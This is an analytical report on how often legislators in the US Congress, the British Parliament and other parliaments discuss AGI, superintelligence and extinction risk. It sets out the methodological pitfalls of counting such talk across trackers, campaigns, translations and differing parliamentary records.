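Roe and Amram ask different questions, so they can count different members. Senator Elissa Slotkin is on Roe's list because she takes AGI seriously, but Roe considers her mostly concerned about losing a race to China, which might not earn a B from Amram. A member who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus, but expects AGI to take a century, could get a good grade from Amram and not be on Roe's list. The total also depends on the threshold, since counting only A grades would give a lower number from the same statements.

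The count can change with the membership, even if nobody changes their mind. Amram rated the next Congress before it met, so a newly elected member could have an A without having spoken in either chamber. Democrats will have the Senate majority that Republicans held in January. If Democrats talk about existential risk more often than Republicans, as Roe's scores suggest, replacing Republicans with Democrats raises the total.

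A tracker that counts every member who has ever raised the subject will also seldom show a decline while the membership stays the same, even if members stop talking about it. Someone who warned about extinction in September 2026 and never again would still be in the total a year later.

Amram checked the House less thoroughly than the Senate, which may also matter. Roe's list has seven senators and 14 House members, so the apparent rise is sixfold in the Senate and more than eightfold in the House. Claude may have graded House members too generously, but the two lists differ in so many ways that other explanations are just as possible.

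Some of the increase is probably real, because Solender reported that the warnings from Anthropic staff in September alarmed Congress. To measure it, a study would need to use the same model and instructions throughout and count how many of the members who served for the whole period made a relevant statement each month. Roe's and Amram's totals can't be converted into monthly counts of this kind.

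DConAI, another recent tracker, covers a wider range of AI topics and graphs support over time. According to Amram, it has probably had less human review. Amram has contacted its makers about merging the projects, which would save work but remove a second set of grades to check against. Comparing the two trackers' grades for the same members before merging would show how much a grade depends on who designed the tracker. Agreement would be reassuring, but less so if both trackers relied on similar language models, which can make the same mistakes.

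### When AI becomes a party issue

The best peer-reviewed evidence on how parties come to disagree about AI comes from state legislatures. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 and case studies of four AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. The survey and the laws predate ChatGPT, and none of them concerned AGI or extinction.

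Democrats and Republicans agreed more about AI's risks than about how to address them. Asked to choose, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than something easy to deal with. But 67 percent of Democrats and only 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to looser forms of oversight. The gap between the parties also varied with how AI was used. 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, while for self-driving vehicles the figures were 28 and 31 percent.

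Only 129 legislators replied, about 2 percent of those invited, and roughly 43 of them were Democrats. With so few replies, the six-point gap between the parties on social and ethical risks has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The true gap could have been 20 points, so the survey is weak evidence that the parties agree on these risks. The differences over regulation and policing are large enough to take more seriously.

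The state laws show how a bill can gain or lose support across parties. Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps decide who stays in jail before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the supporters focused on transparency and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, but some Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race.

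Jacobson and colleagues conclude that parties divide when AI is tied to an issue they already disagree on, or when a bill would require stronger government action. They also found that the choice of witnesses matters, since legislators of both parties were willing to hear academics on ethical questions. If this holds in Congress, the parties would broadly agree that extinction is worth discussing, but would disagree once a bill creates a powerful regulator or bans something.

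Events in 2026 fit that prediction only in part. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had jointly pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Eight days later, *'I'm not buying it'* (Raw Story, 2026) described Republicans in Congress who dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab. These Republicans disputed the danger itself, before any question of regulation came up. They seemed to trust the technology but not the largest AI companies, so they might have taken the warnings more seriously from academics than from people who worked at one of those companies.

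The parties sound alike on China but want different policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) found that politicians use the race to justify many different plans, and that less regulation is a favourite among Republicans. The same argument can also support export controls, which restrict what companies may sell abroad. A tracker that measures how often members mention China will therefore show agreement that may not hold when they vote.

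Democrats also disagree among themselves. Mollenkamp's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* contrasts those who seek compromise, such as Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a draft bipartisan framework, with those who want sweeping regulation. Even some of the most progressive proposals may have attracted Republican support, which suggests that the parties do not simply divide into one that is cautious about AI and one that is enthusiastic.

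## What lies behind the rise of superintelligence in the British Parliament's record?

Members of several parties in the British Parliament have raised superintelligence, and much of what they said dates from December 2025 to February 2026. There seems to be no published count of "superintelligence", "AGI" or "existential risk" in Hansard or the Congressional Record, so nobody can say how steep the rise was. The transcripts show who used these terms and, in some cases, where the wording came from.

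### A study of AI debates in general

The closest thing to a count of superintelligence talk in Parliament covers all talk of AI. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, a blog post by the researcher Ajda Pretnar Žagar, describes a half-year effort to find out how British members talk about AI. The group started with speeches from 2015 to July 2022 and kept the 1,025 that mentioned "AI" or "artificial intelligence". More than 250 of these came from 2018, partly because Parliament debated a Lords report on AI that year and partly because "AI" had become a catchphrase, which one MP simply listed between machine learning and the internet of things.

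Many speeches mention AI only as an example, so the researchers then kept only the sentences that contained the term. Software sorted these sentences by similarity into four groups, a number the researchers chose. The groups concerned healthcare, data protection, Brexit and industry.

The researchers collected another 501 speeches given between December 2022 and April 2024, and a new group about the risks of AI appeared. Pretnar Žagar connects it with the Bletchley Park summit. The shift may well be real, but the researchers also changed how they chose speeches. The earlier set includes passing mentions of AI in debates on any subject, while the later one contains only speeches from debates with AI in the title, where members have much more time to discuss risks. The group also doesn't separate extinction from other risks.

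Several standard techniques were nearly useless. The first word cloud mostly showed parliamentary courtesies such as "noble Lady", which the researchers had to filter out. They also drew a network of the words that occur within five words of "AI", "artificial" or "intelligence". The network was so dense that even when they cut it down to the 30 best-connected words, every word was linked to every other.

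Word enrichment worked best. It picks out words that are significantly more frequent in one year than in the whole collection. It showed members' attention moving from automation in 2017 to defence in 2021 and the Bletchley summit in 2023. The same test would probably pick out "superintelligent" for the winter of 2025–26, but it couldn't show how many members had used the word.

### The winter of 2025–26 and after

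On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall. He promised to cover "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that reprints Hansard. Most of the other speakers did not discuss the end of the world. They talked about chatbots that give children dangerous advice, deepfakes, lost jobs and pirated novels, and one MP explained why he had shut down an AI copy of himself. Only Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, called for a global ban on superintelligence. Ayoub Khan said that few things pose greater risks than AGI, but most of his speech was about misinformation.

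The Lords returned to the subject at least five times in the next eight weeks. On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", as Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records. On 22 January a peer mentioned AGI, superintelligence and human extinction in one sentence during a question. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* lists that question under the subtitle "UK Preparedness", so a search of debate titles for any of the three terms would miss it.

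Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked on 26 January how the government planned to regulate superintelligent AI, and three days later he opened a debate on an international moratorium. On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Berger then thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI "is expected to emerge" in the next couple of years, a much firmer claim than he had made.

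The next table shows how many members used "superintelligence", "superintelligent" or "ASI" in four of these proceedings. It counts ministers separately and leaves out a chair and a whip who spoke only to keep time.

| Proceeding | Members who spoke | Members who used a term | Did the minister use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons debate, 10 December | 19 | 4 | No |
| Lords question, 26 January | 6 | 6 | Yes |
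| Lords debate, 29 January | 10 | 9 | No |
| Lords question, 3 February | 7 | 3 | Yes |

Many of the peers who used these words did not want a ban. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), ten peers spoke on 29 January. Five supported a moratorium or prohibition, and the other five opposed one or doubted it could work. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Lord Markham worried that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first. Baroness Neville-Jones was the only speaker who used none of the terms, but a search for "ASI" would still find her speech because the transcript has her praising the "ASI Security Institute". She must have meant the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

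The subject came up again on 20 May, when an MP asked about warnings of "existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats". In the copy on Westminster Brief, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lists existing regulations, new powers over chatbots and the work of the AI Security Institute, but doesn't comment on the existential risks. The copy omits the name of the MP who asked, so it can't be used to count speakers.

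On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, with large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a global ban. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. A week later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government had said it was not the right approach. They made the request in a letter, so a count of speeches would miss most of the signatories.

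### Ministers who give the same answer

On 3 December 2025 Narayan answered an MP's written question about superintelligence. He wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and ASI, but that the government had to take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Two weeks later Baroness Lloyd answered a peer's question with the same two paragraphs word for word, leaving out only Narayan's closing sentence (Parallel Parliament).

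Both answers contain "Artificial General Intelligence", "Artificial Superintelligence" and "loss of control". A researcher who searches the written answers database as well as Hansard would therefore find each term twice, once from a minister in each House, although their department wrote only one text.

To catch near-copies like these, a program can cut each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compare the runs:

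overlap = runs found in both texts ÷ runs found in at least one of them

Narayan's answer has 129 words, which make 125 runs. Lloyd's has 105 words and 101 runs, all of which also occur in Narayan's. The overlap is therefore 101 ÷ 125, or about 0.81. Two answers written independently would usually score close to zero.

Spoken answers are harder to match. In the exchange on Parallel Parliament, Lloyd said on 26 January that superintelligence was "the subject of ongoing debate", and on 3 February Leong said there was "considerable debate" around it. Both then said that "the AI Security Institute helps the Government assess" risks. Both were plainly using the same briefing, but the rest of the wording differs so much that the overlap would be low, so someone has to read the answers to notice.

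Whether to delete the copies depends on what a study is measuring. A study of how often the subject comes up should include both exchanges, since two members did ask two questions. A study of whether the government is growing more worried should count the repeated text as one statement, since ministers will repeat it as often as members ask. Ministers seem to use the word "superintelligence" mainly when they have to. Lloyd wound up the moratorium debate on 29 January without saying it.

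### From speech turns to members

Websites that reprint Hansard also create duplicates. Parallel Parliament has the full debate of 29 January and reprints Lloyd's speech on a page of ministerial extracts and Hunt's on a page of his own contributions. A program that downloads all three pages will count both speeches twice. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) puts Hunt's name above the answer Lloyd gave on 26 January, so a program could attribute the government's position to Hunt, who was questioning it. Official Hansard is the safer source, and its dates and column numbers make it easy to check whether two passages are the same speech.

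To separate ministers from other members, the researcher needs to know what each person's job was on the day, because a search for the word "minister" is not enough. Leong's title is Government Whip, but he was answering for the government. Baroness Blake has the same kind of title, but she spoke on 29 January only to remind peers of the four-minute limit. Lloyd appears as a whip in December and as a junior minister in January. Viscount Camrose, who asked a question on 26 January, had been AI minister under the previous government. The researcher should also mark opposition spokespeople, who are neither ministers nor backbenchers.

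In the four proceedings in the table, 28 speech turns contain one of the terms. Three are by ministers, which leaves 25. These come from 19 members (15 peers and four MPs), because Hunt, Tarassenko and a few others spoke more than once. The rule in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* would not combine these repeat turns, because it counts a member again whenever someone else speaks in between. The transcripts also list "Noble Lords" as a speaker when peers call out "Labour!" together, and software has to leave such entries out. Mohamed has two of the 25 turns, and one qualifies only because he thanked someone whose book has "Superintelligence" in its title.

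Nineteen members is still a lot for four sittings, so the talk did not come from just one or two enthusiasts, though repetition exaggerates the amount somewhat.

### Words from a campaign

At least six of the 19 have public ties to ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence and has been briefing British legislators since September 2024. On 29 January, Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it for its support, and Fairfax had thanked it three weeks earlier for helping him prepare his speech. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Camrose, Foster and Baroness Ritchie as supporters, and ControlAI also names Lord Clement-Jones as one. Berger leads a campaign through ControlAI for the government to recognize superintelligence as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026).

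In one case, the wording reveals the source. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reproduces ControlAI's statement, which begins by saying that "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" want the risk of extinction to be a global priority. Fairfax attributed the same demand to "Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and CEOs of AI companies".

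Shared quotations are weaker evidence. Fairfax and Hunt both quoted the head of MI5 on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and Baroness Cass remarked on 8 January, in Parallel Parliament's copy of the debate, that she could drop some of her quotes because peers had already heard them. But a briefing by the House of Lords Library, written for all members before that debate, also quotes the MI5 speech at length. (It includes his assurance that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. Fairfax went on to recommend the film *Ex Machina*.)

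Sobel's bill is the clearest case. ControlAI drafted it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. ControlAI published it the day before Sobel introduced it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Any of the bill's wording that appears in Hansard therefore originated with ControlAI.

ControlAI also takes credit for the debates themselves, claiming in its *2025 Impact report* that it "sparked" two of them in the Lords. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza also attributes the debates to the campaign, but discloses belonging to a community that works with the group. The claim is plausible, given how many speakers thanked ControlAI, but there was other news to react to. On 29 January, Hunt cited a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that week, and a remark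 by the head of Google DeepMind a week earlier that he would support a pause if everyone else joined in. García Martínez also partly credits the harm AI was already doing and the speed of its progress.

Members who adopt a campaign's wording still choose to do so, and some turn ControlAI down. Before the campaign began, MPs and their staff warned the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By May 2026, 93 members of the two Houses had signed, though lgonza estimates that only about half of ControlAI's meetings succeed. Fairfax told the Lords that he had first spoken about the subject in his twenties and again two years earlier, before ControlAI's briefings started. Sobel has defended the campaign under his own name, and his article calls for international talks as well as regulation at home.

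Supporters don't always use the campaign's words. Anneliese Dodds and Sarah Russell are on ControlAI's list, but neither mentioned superintelligence on 10 December, though they may have signed after that date. Dodds mostly asked about chatbots and other online harms, and Russell talked at length about bias against women.

Outside help is also normal in Parliament. Mohamed thanked PauseAI, another campaign group. Lord Stevenson told the Lords that his speech was entirely his own work, but thanked a research centre in Glasgow for recent discussions. Companies have far better access to ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, against about one with ControlAI. If ministers used any of the industry's phrases in their answers, these would be harder to trace, because no minister in these debates thanked a company for help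 with a speech.

The campaign matters to a count mainly because members did not decide to speak independently of one another. Nineteen members who had each come to the subject alone would be better evidence of widespread concern than 19 of whom at least six have ties to one group, ControlAI. Researchers could measure the group's influence by comparing what each member said before and after meeting it with what members who had not yet met it said in the same months. They would need the meeting dates and enough members who had spoken about AI before anyone briefed them.

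## Can counts from different parliaments be compared?

To learn whether legislators outside Britain and the United States have discussed superintelligence, researchers need a method that works across languages and very different official records. Chueri and Törnberg have come closest to such a method with their September 2026 study of 33 parliaments. The study is about AI and work, not AGI or extinction, but comparing extinction talk would involve the same obstacles.

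### Thirty-three parliaments on AI and work

The study covers January 2023 to April 2026 and includes the United States, Britain, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and most of western Europe. Chueri and Törnberg chose countries whose official records they could split into separate speeches with a date and a speaker, so the countries are not a random sample. They wrote a program for each country because some parliaments publish structured data and others only web pages or PDFs. They left out procedural remarks and anything said from the chair.

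The broad search used dictionaries of AI, automation and algorithm terms in the countries' own languages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then screened the results in the original language and kept the speeches that connected the technology to work. A speech counted as directly relevant if it linked AI to topics such as jobs, pay, skills or control in the workplace, and as indirectly relevant if the link was looser, for example through productivity.

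| Stage | Speeches | Share of all speeches |
|---|---|---|
| All speeches | 1,514,950 | 100% |
| Retrieved by the dictionaries | 19,411 | 1.28% |
| About AI and work | 5,317 | 0.35% |
| Directly about AI and work | 3,076 | 0.20% |

The model did all of this on two days in July 2026, so changes in the model can't explain differences between years.

Two human coders checked 728 speeches. On the main sample of 538, the model and the lead coder agreed 97.8 percent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.947. The other 190 speeches were chosen to be difficult and included many borderline cases and earlier disagreements. On these, kappa was 0.679. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how well a study of extinction would do, because so much talk of extinction consists of quoted warnings and passing remarks. Both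 figures also combine all the languages, and they measure the performance of the model rather than the dictionaries, so they would not show whether the Estonian dictionary, for example, had missed half the relevant speeches.

Talk of AI grew over the period, and talk of AI and work grew much faster. The last two rows of this table follow from the first two.

| | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
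| Retrieved speeches, as a share of all speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| Share of retrieved speeches that concern work | 18.0% | 33.8% |
| AI and work, as a share of all speeches | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| Everything else retrieved, as a share of all speeches | 0.87% | 1.13% |

Speeches on AI and work tripled as a share of the total, while the rest grew by about 30 percent. Any speeches on extinction, unless they also discuss jobs, are in the last row, mixed with speeches on every other use of AI and on automation and algorithms that may not concern AI. The series begins after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what changed when the chatbot appeared.

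Taiwan and Singapore devoted the largest share of their speeches to AI and work. Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the countries that most often presented AI as a threat to workers, while the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly towards presenting it as an opportunity. The comparison includes countries with as few as 25 speeches that clearly took one view or the other, so a single debate could change a country's position. Chueri and Törnberg advise caution about national rankings.

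Their comparison of parties is more reliable, because the statistical model gives each country its own baseline:

log-odds that a speech contains a frame = average + year + party family + country + individual party

The model's country term accounts for differences in tone between parliaments, so the model mostly compares parties within the same parliament. Party families discussed AI and work to a similar extent, but what they said differed greatly. Among speeches that took a clear view, which could mention both threats and opportunities, about nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat and fewer than one in three mentioned an opportunity. For liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right parties, 80 to 86 percent mentioned an opportunity and about a third mentioned a threat. Social democrats mentioned both about equally often. Government parties were more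 positive than opposition parties, but this difference was smaller than the one between party families.

Investment and support for adoption made up 55.2 percent of the proposed responses, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation for workers who lose out only 2.3 percent.

*Towards a Shared Prosperity in an Age of Intelligent Machines* (Procházka, 2026) found that being in government mattered far more than ideology for support of measures such as robot taxes, basic income and retraining. In 24 European parliaments between 2015 and 2022, members of governing parties were 35 to 37 percentage points more likely than the opposition to support such measures. Moving one step along a left-right scale from 0 to 10 changed the likelihood by at most about one point. Procházka recorded support for policies, and governing parties presumably defend whatever policy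 is under discussion. Chueri and Törnberg instead recorded how speakers described AI. A study of extinction could get either result, depending on whether it labelled members' fears or their support for a ban.

Counts of "threat" talk also include concerns other than extinction. In Chueri and Törnberg's study, 53.1 percent of the threat content concerned lost jobs and income. Another 14.8 percent concerned falling behind in the AI economy, which is usually an argument for developing AI faster. Spain's high rate of threat talk therefore doesn't show whether its members of parliament fear superintelligence.

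### AGI and extinction in other parliaments

Nobody seems to have published a count of AGI, superintelligence or extinction language for Australia, Canada, India, Japan or the European Parliament. There are individual examples, but a study of speeches in full sittings would miss most of them.

In Canada, the examples come from the House of Commons ethics committee. One witness asked the government to recognize superintelligence as a security threat that "poses an extinction risk to humanity" (House of Commons of Canada). ControlAI's campaign makes much the same request in Britain. According to openparliament.ca (2026), which republishes the Canadian record, another witness, David Krueger, spoke on 2 February 2026 of companies that attract investment on the premise that they will build AGI and superintelligence. Three days later a member, Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois, asked the AI minister,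 Evan Solomon, whether he recommended pausing AGI and whether he would work with other countries so that nobody was overtaken in the race to superintelligence. The chair was short of time and said he almost needed "a one-word answer" from Solomon (openparliament.ca).

In Australia, Julian Hill raised AGI in the House of Representatives on 6 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. Hill (2023), in *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, called the chatbot a significant step towards AGI. He opened with a passage on students cheating and then admitted that ChatGPT had written it, so the official record attributes the chatbot's words to him. In May 2026 an assistant minister, Andrew Leigh, went much further. De Silva, in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, reported that Leigh would use a public lecture to name rogue AI and engineered pandemics as the most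 likely ways for the human species to end in the next hundred years. A count of parliamentary speeches would not include that lecture.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note in *AI going rogue?* (2026). She is not a member of the Parliament, so a count limited to members would leave her out. Some members have expressed similar fears elsewhere. At a meeting in Brussels in February 2026, Brando Benifei called loss of control a real threat, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. PauseAI took part in the meeting and wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so it had reason to report the most worried remarks.

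Goldmann, in *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, compared 18 documents from the European Parliament with 25 from the German Bundestag and coded about 1,400 narratives by hand. In the preliminary results, "stories of control" are the most common in both. In these stories AI causes problems that policy can manage, which is nearly the opposite of "loss of control". The next most common are stories of rising in the European Parliament and stories of decline in the Bundestag. The Bundestag may therefore be gloomier about AI, but this doesn't show that it is more worried about extinction.

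Elsewhere, members have discussed related ideas in other words. According to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, a member worried in a committee debate that the next step might be AI that can improve AI, with consequences people could not always foresee. The passage contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". In Japan, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), a resolution that the lower house's cabinet committee attached to an AI bill, asks the government to promote research on "AI alignment". It explains this as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The Japanese text borrows the English word "alignment", so a translated list of words for AGI and extinction would miss it.

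### Words that change meaning in translation

The easiest way to build a multilingual dictionary is to translate the English search words, but the translations often have other common meanings.

| English term | Possible translation | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | French and Spanish "IAG" | Generative AI, such as ChatGPT |
| AGI | German "starke KI" (strong AI) | AI with consciousness |
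| Extinction | Spanish "extinción" | Putting out fires, or ending a job contract |
| Existential | German "existenzbedrohend" | Likely to put a farm or business out of business |
| Loss of control | German "Kontrollverlust" | Often the state's loss of control over migration |

A count of "IAG" would probably rise steeply after 2022 even if nobody in France or Spain mentioned AGI, because the abbreviation can also stand for generative AI. A count of "extinción" would rise in years when Spain had many forest fires, because the word also means putting out fires. German speakers use "AGI" too, but Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a network of German AI experts, warns that they give it very different meanings, from a technical specification to a vision of the future. An older term, "starke KI", dates from the 1980s and originally described a machine that would fully reproduce human intelligence,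 including consciousness. A member who dismisses "starke KI" may therefore be denying that machines can be conscious, rather than that they can outperform people.

Another approach is to translate the speeches instead of the search words. ParlaMint, a collection of transcripts from 29 European national and regional parliaments, has a machine-translated English version, which *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* used to find speeches on a rare subject. In a sample of 34,800 speeches, only 145 concerned public lands, such as national parks, and a classifier trained on the sample had an F1 score of only 0.30 for that category. The researchers then searched the English translations for phrases such as "national park" and "forest fire", and used GPT-4o to check the results. This produced another 779 speeches, and F1 rose to 0.80.

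The same method could find speeches about extinction in twenty languages at once. Annotation should still use the original text, because a translation program may well turn a farmer's "existenzbedrohend" (threatening his livelihood) into "existential threat", creating a false match.

A classifier's accuracy can differ between parliaments even when their languages are very similar. The improved classifier had an F1 above 0.70 for Serbian, 0.68 for Croatian and 0.64 for Bosnian. Speakers of these languages understand each other easily, so language is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers attribute the low Bosnian score to less structured debates and vaguer speeches. Such differences can distort comparisons. If two parliaments each have 100 speeches on extinction, and a classifier finds 90 percent of them in one and 60 percent in the other, the first will appear to discuss extinction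 50 percent more than the second.

The European Parliament has this problem within a single chamber. Its debates have not had official translations since 2012, according to *Europarl-ST* (2019), so researchers have to search the original languages or translate the speeches themselves. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that many texts labelled as translations in one older database were copies of the original speech, so a search of all the versions could count one English speech several times. For the AI debates of 2000 to 2023, Kubli put 15 languages through Google Translate, kept six in the original, and dropped Bosnian, Irish, Latvian and Maltese. The dropped languages made up a tiny part of the debates, but the results leave out speeches that Latvian and Maltese members gave in their own languages.

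### Differences between the records

Chueri and Törnberg used only full sittings of the lower house, or of the single chamber in countries that have only one. This is sensible for comparing 33 countries, but it would exclude much of the talk about superintelligence. Sanders, for example, gave his February 2026 speech in the Senate. In four British proceedings between 10 December 2025 and 3 February 2026, 19 members other than ministers used "superintelligence" or a variant. Fifteen were peers and the four MPs spoke in Westminster Hall, so a count limited to the main Commons Chamber would include none of them. Committee proceedings would also be excluded, including those of the Canadian ethics committee and the American hearing on China.

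Speaking rules affect the number of speeches and how much members can fit into them. When the Lords debated superintelligence on 29 January, Lord Tarassenko joked that making an intelligent speech in four minutes would take "a superhuman effort", according to Parallel Parliament. At a Dutch committee debate, members had five minutes each and could make four interruptions, according to a transcript on the website of the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate. Short time limits allow more members to speak, and each interruption can add several turns to the transcript.

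The length of a typical turn therefore varies a great deal. In Portugal, turns average 95 words, but half have 19 or fewer, and the longest has 16,558, according to *PTPARL-D* (2020). British speeches average 223 words, with a median of 99, according to *ParliaBench* (2025). If members of both parliaments mentioned AGI once every 10,000 words, each time in a different turn, the term would appear in 2.2 percent of British turns and just under 1 percent of Portuguese ones. Counting turns would make British members seem to discuss AGI more than twice as much, although both groups use the term equally often.

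Editing is probably a smaller problem. Finnish transcribers remove slips of the tongue and change colloquial grammar to the written form (*Finnish Parliament ASR corpus*, 2022), but this should rarely affect a word like "superintelligence". The House of Commons of Canada (2026) describes its committee transcripts as "edited and revised". Masuyama and Matsuda (2023), in *国会審議における同形異音語の分析*, note that the written record of Japan's parliament, the Diet, doesn't contain everything that happens there, and use video to study how members pronounce words.

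Procházka concludes that the number of speeches differs between parliaments because of how they record speeches, not how active they are, and so compares the shares of supportive and opposing speeches instead. The differences come from the records rather than the software that reads them. When Procházka extracted speeches from three parliaments independently of ParlaMint, the results matched ParlaMint's exactly for Estonia and came within 1 percent for the Czech Republic and 3 percent for Austria.

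A simple equation shows which comparisons survive:

observed share = recording factor × true share

Suppose parliament A prints so many interruptions as separate turns that AI's recorded share of speeches is half its true share, while parliament B prints none and its recorded share is accurate. AI's true share rises from 2 to 4 percent in A, but the records show a rise from 1 to 2 percent. In B, it rises from 1.5 to 2.25 percent. B wrongly appears to talk more about AI in both years, but the records still show correctly that the share doubled in A and rose by half in B. Proportional changes within a parliament are therefore easier to compare than levels, as long as the recording rules stay the same. False matches have to be removed first, because they add to the count instead of multiplying it, which can distort the proportional change.

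Publication delays can make talk of AI appear to rise when it hasn't. For example, if two parliaments have the same number of speeches, and 2 percent of speeches in the first and 1 percent in the second are about AI, their combined share is 1.5 percent. If the second parliament is several months behind with its transcripts, the combined share for the latest period will be 2 percent, although neither parliament's share has changed.

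The choice of countries also depends on who publishes usable records. ParlaMint, the big European collection, lacks Germany, Ireland and Slovakia even in the newer version that Procházka used. *Multi-aspect Multilingual and Cross-lingual Parliamentary Speech Analysis* (2022) adds that the quality of the text and speaker information varies by language. The ParlaMint version behind *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* mostly ends in mid-2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, while Chueri and Törnberg's collection begins shortly after it.

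Some records would help with comparison. Trechsel and Canalejo-Molero, in *The Supply-Side of Digitalization Politics*, are analysing 1.7 million Swiss parliamentary contributions from 1999 to 2023, though on digital technology in general. Their preliminary finding is that the usual party divisions explain members' positions poorly. Sketch Engine's *ParlaTalk*, a set of national collections that update automatically, had reached 2.8 billion words by July 2025. But searchable records can still be hard to search well. Japan's Digital Agency, in *[Explanation of Government AI GENAI App] Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026), presents an AI tool for officials who draft ministers' answers, because they have to reword keyword searches repeatedly to find earlier answers.

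### A minimum design

Iakovlev notes that studies using language models to measure something new across several countries and years are still rare. A valid comparison of talk about extinction and loss of control would need at least the following.

1. The series starts two or three years before ChatGPT and ends on a date by which every parliament has published its transcripts. It compares the same months of each year, since budget debates and recesses come round annually.
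2. Full sittings of the lower or only chamber form the common core. Upper houses, committees and written questions appear separately, and so do ministers, witnesses and guests such as von der Leyen.
3. Native speakers write a broad dictionary for AI in each language, and the search retrieves every speech about AI, not only those with a word for extinction. "Artificial intelligence" is much easier to translate than "existential risk", so this avoids most of the false friends. It still misses members who speak only of "machines".
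4. One model labels all the speeches in the original languages with one codebook, which separates members who assert the risk from those who report, question or deny it. A word list is a poor substitute. In tests on the tone of parliamentary speeches, *ParlaSpeech 3.0* (2025) gives a dictionary's average correlation as 0.408, against 0.807 for GPT-4o.
5. People who know each parliament check the labels for that parliament, before and after ChatGPT. Estimating a recall of 90 percent to within 10 points takes about 35 speeches that really are about extinction, and many parliaments won't have that many.
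6. The main result is the share of each parliament's members who assert the risk at least once a year. The number of members doesn't depend on how stenographers divide up speeches, though members of small parliaments may get more chances to speak.

The fifth requirement needn't take much work. Chueri and Törnberg's dictionaries retrieved an average of about 590 speeches per parliament over 40 months. Where a parliament has too few speeches on extinction for a proper test, someone who knows the language could read all of its AI speeches in a few weeks.

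Even then, small differences between countries would mean little. Suppose two parliaments have 200 members each, and six members assert an extinction risk in one and two in the other. A headline could say that the first country's legislators are three times as worried, based on a difference of four people. But if members of both parliaments were equally likely to assert the risk, a split of eight people at least that uneven would still occur nearly three times in ten.

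## What do the counts show about what legislators believe?

If three times as many members warned of extinction this year as last year, it would be natural to conclude that three times as many believe the warning. Transformer made a similar inference when it took one House hearing as a sign that Washington was waking up to AGI. But the number of members who give the warning also depends on how readily believers and non-believers give it:

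share who say it = w × s + (1 − w) × u

Here *w* is the share of members who are worried, *s* is the share of worried members who say so on the record, and *u* is the share of unworried members who say on the record that they are worried. In this invented chamber of 400 members, the same 80 are worried in both years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried members who say so | 20 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
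| Other members who say it | 16 of 320 | 32 of 320 |
| All who say it | 36 | 72 |

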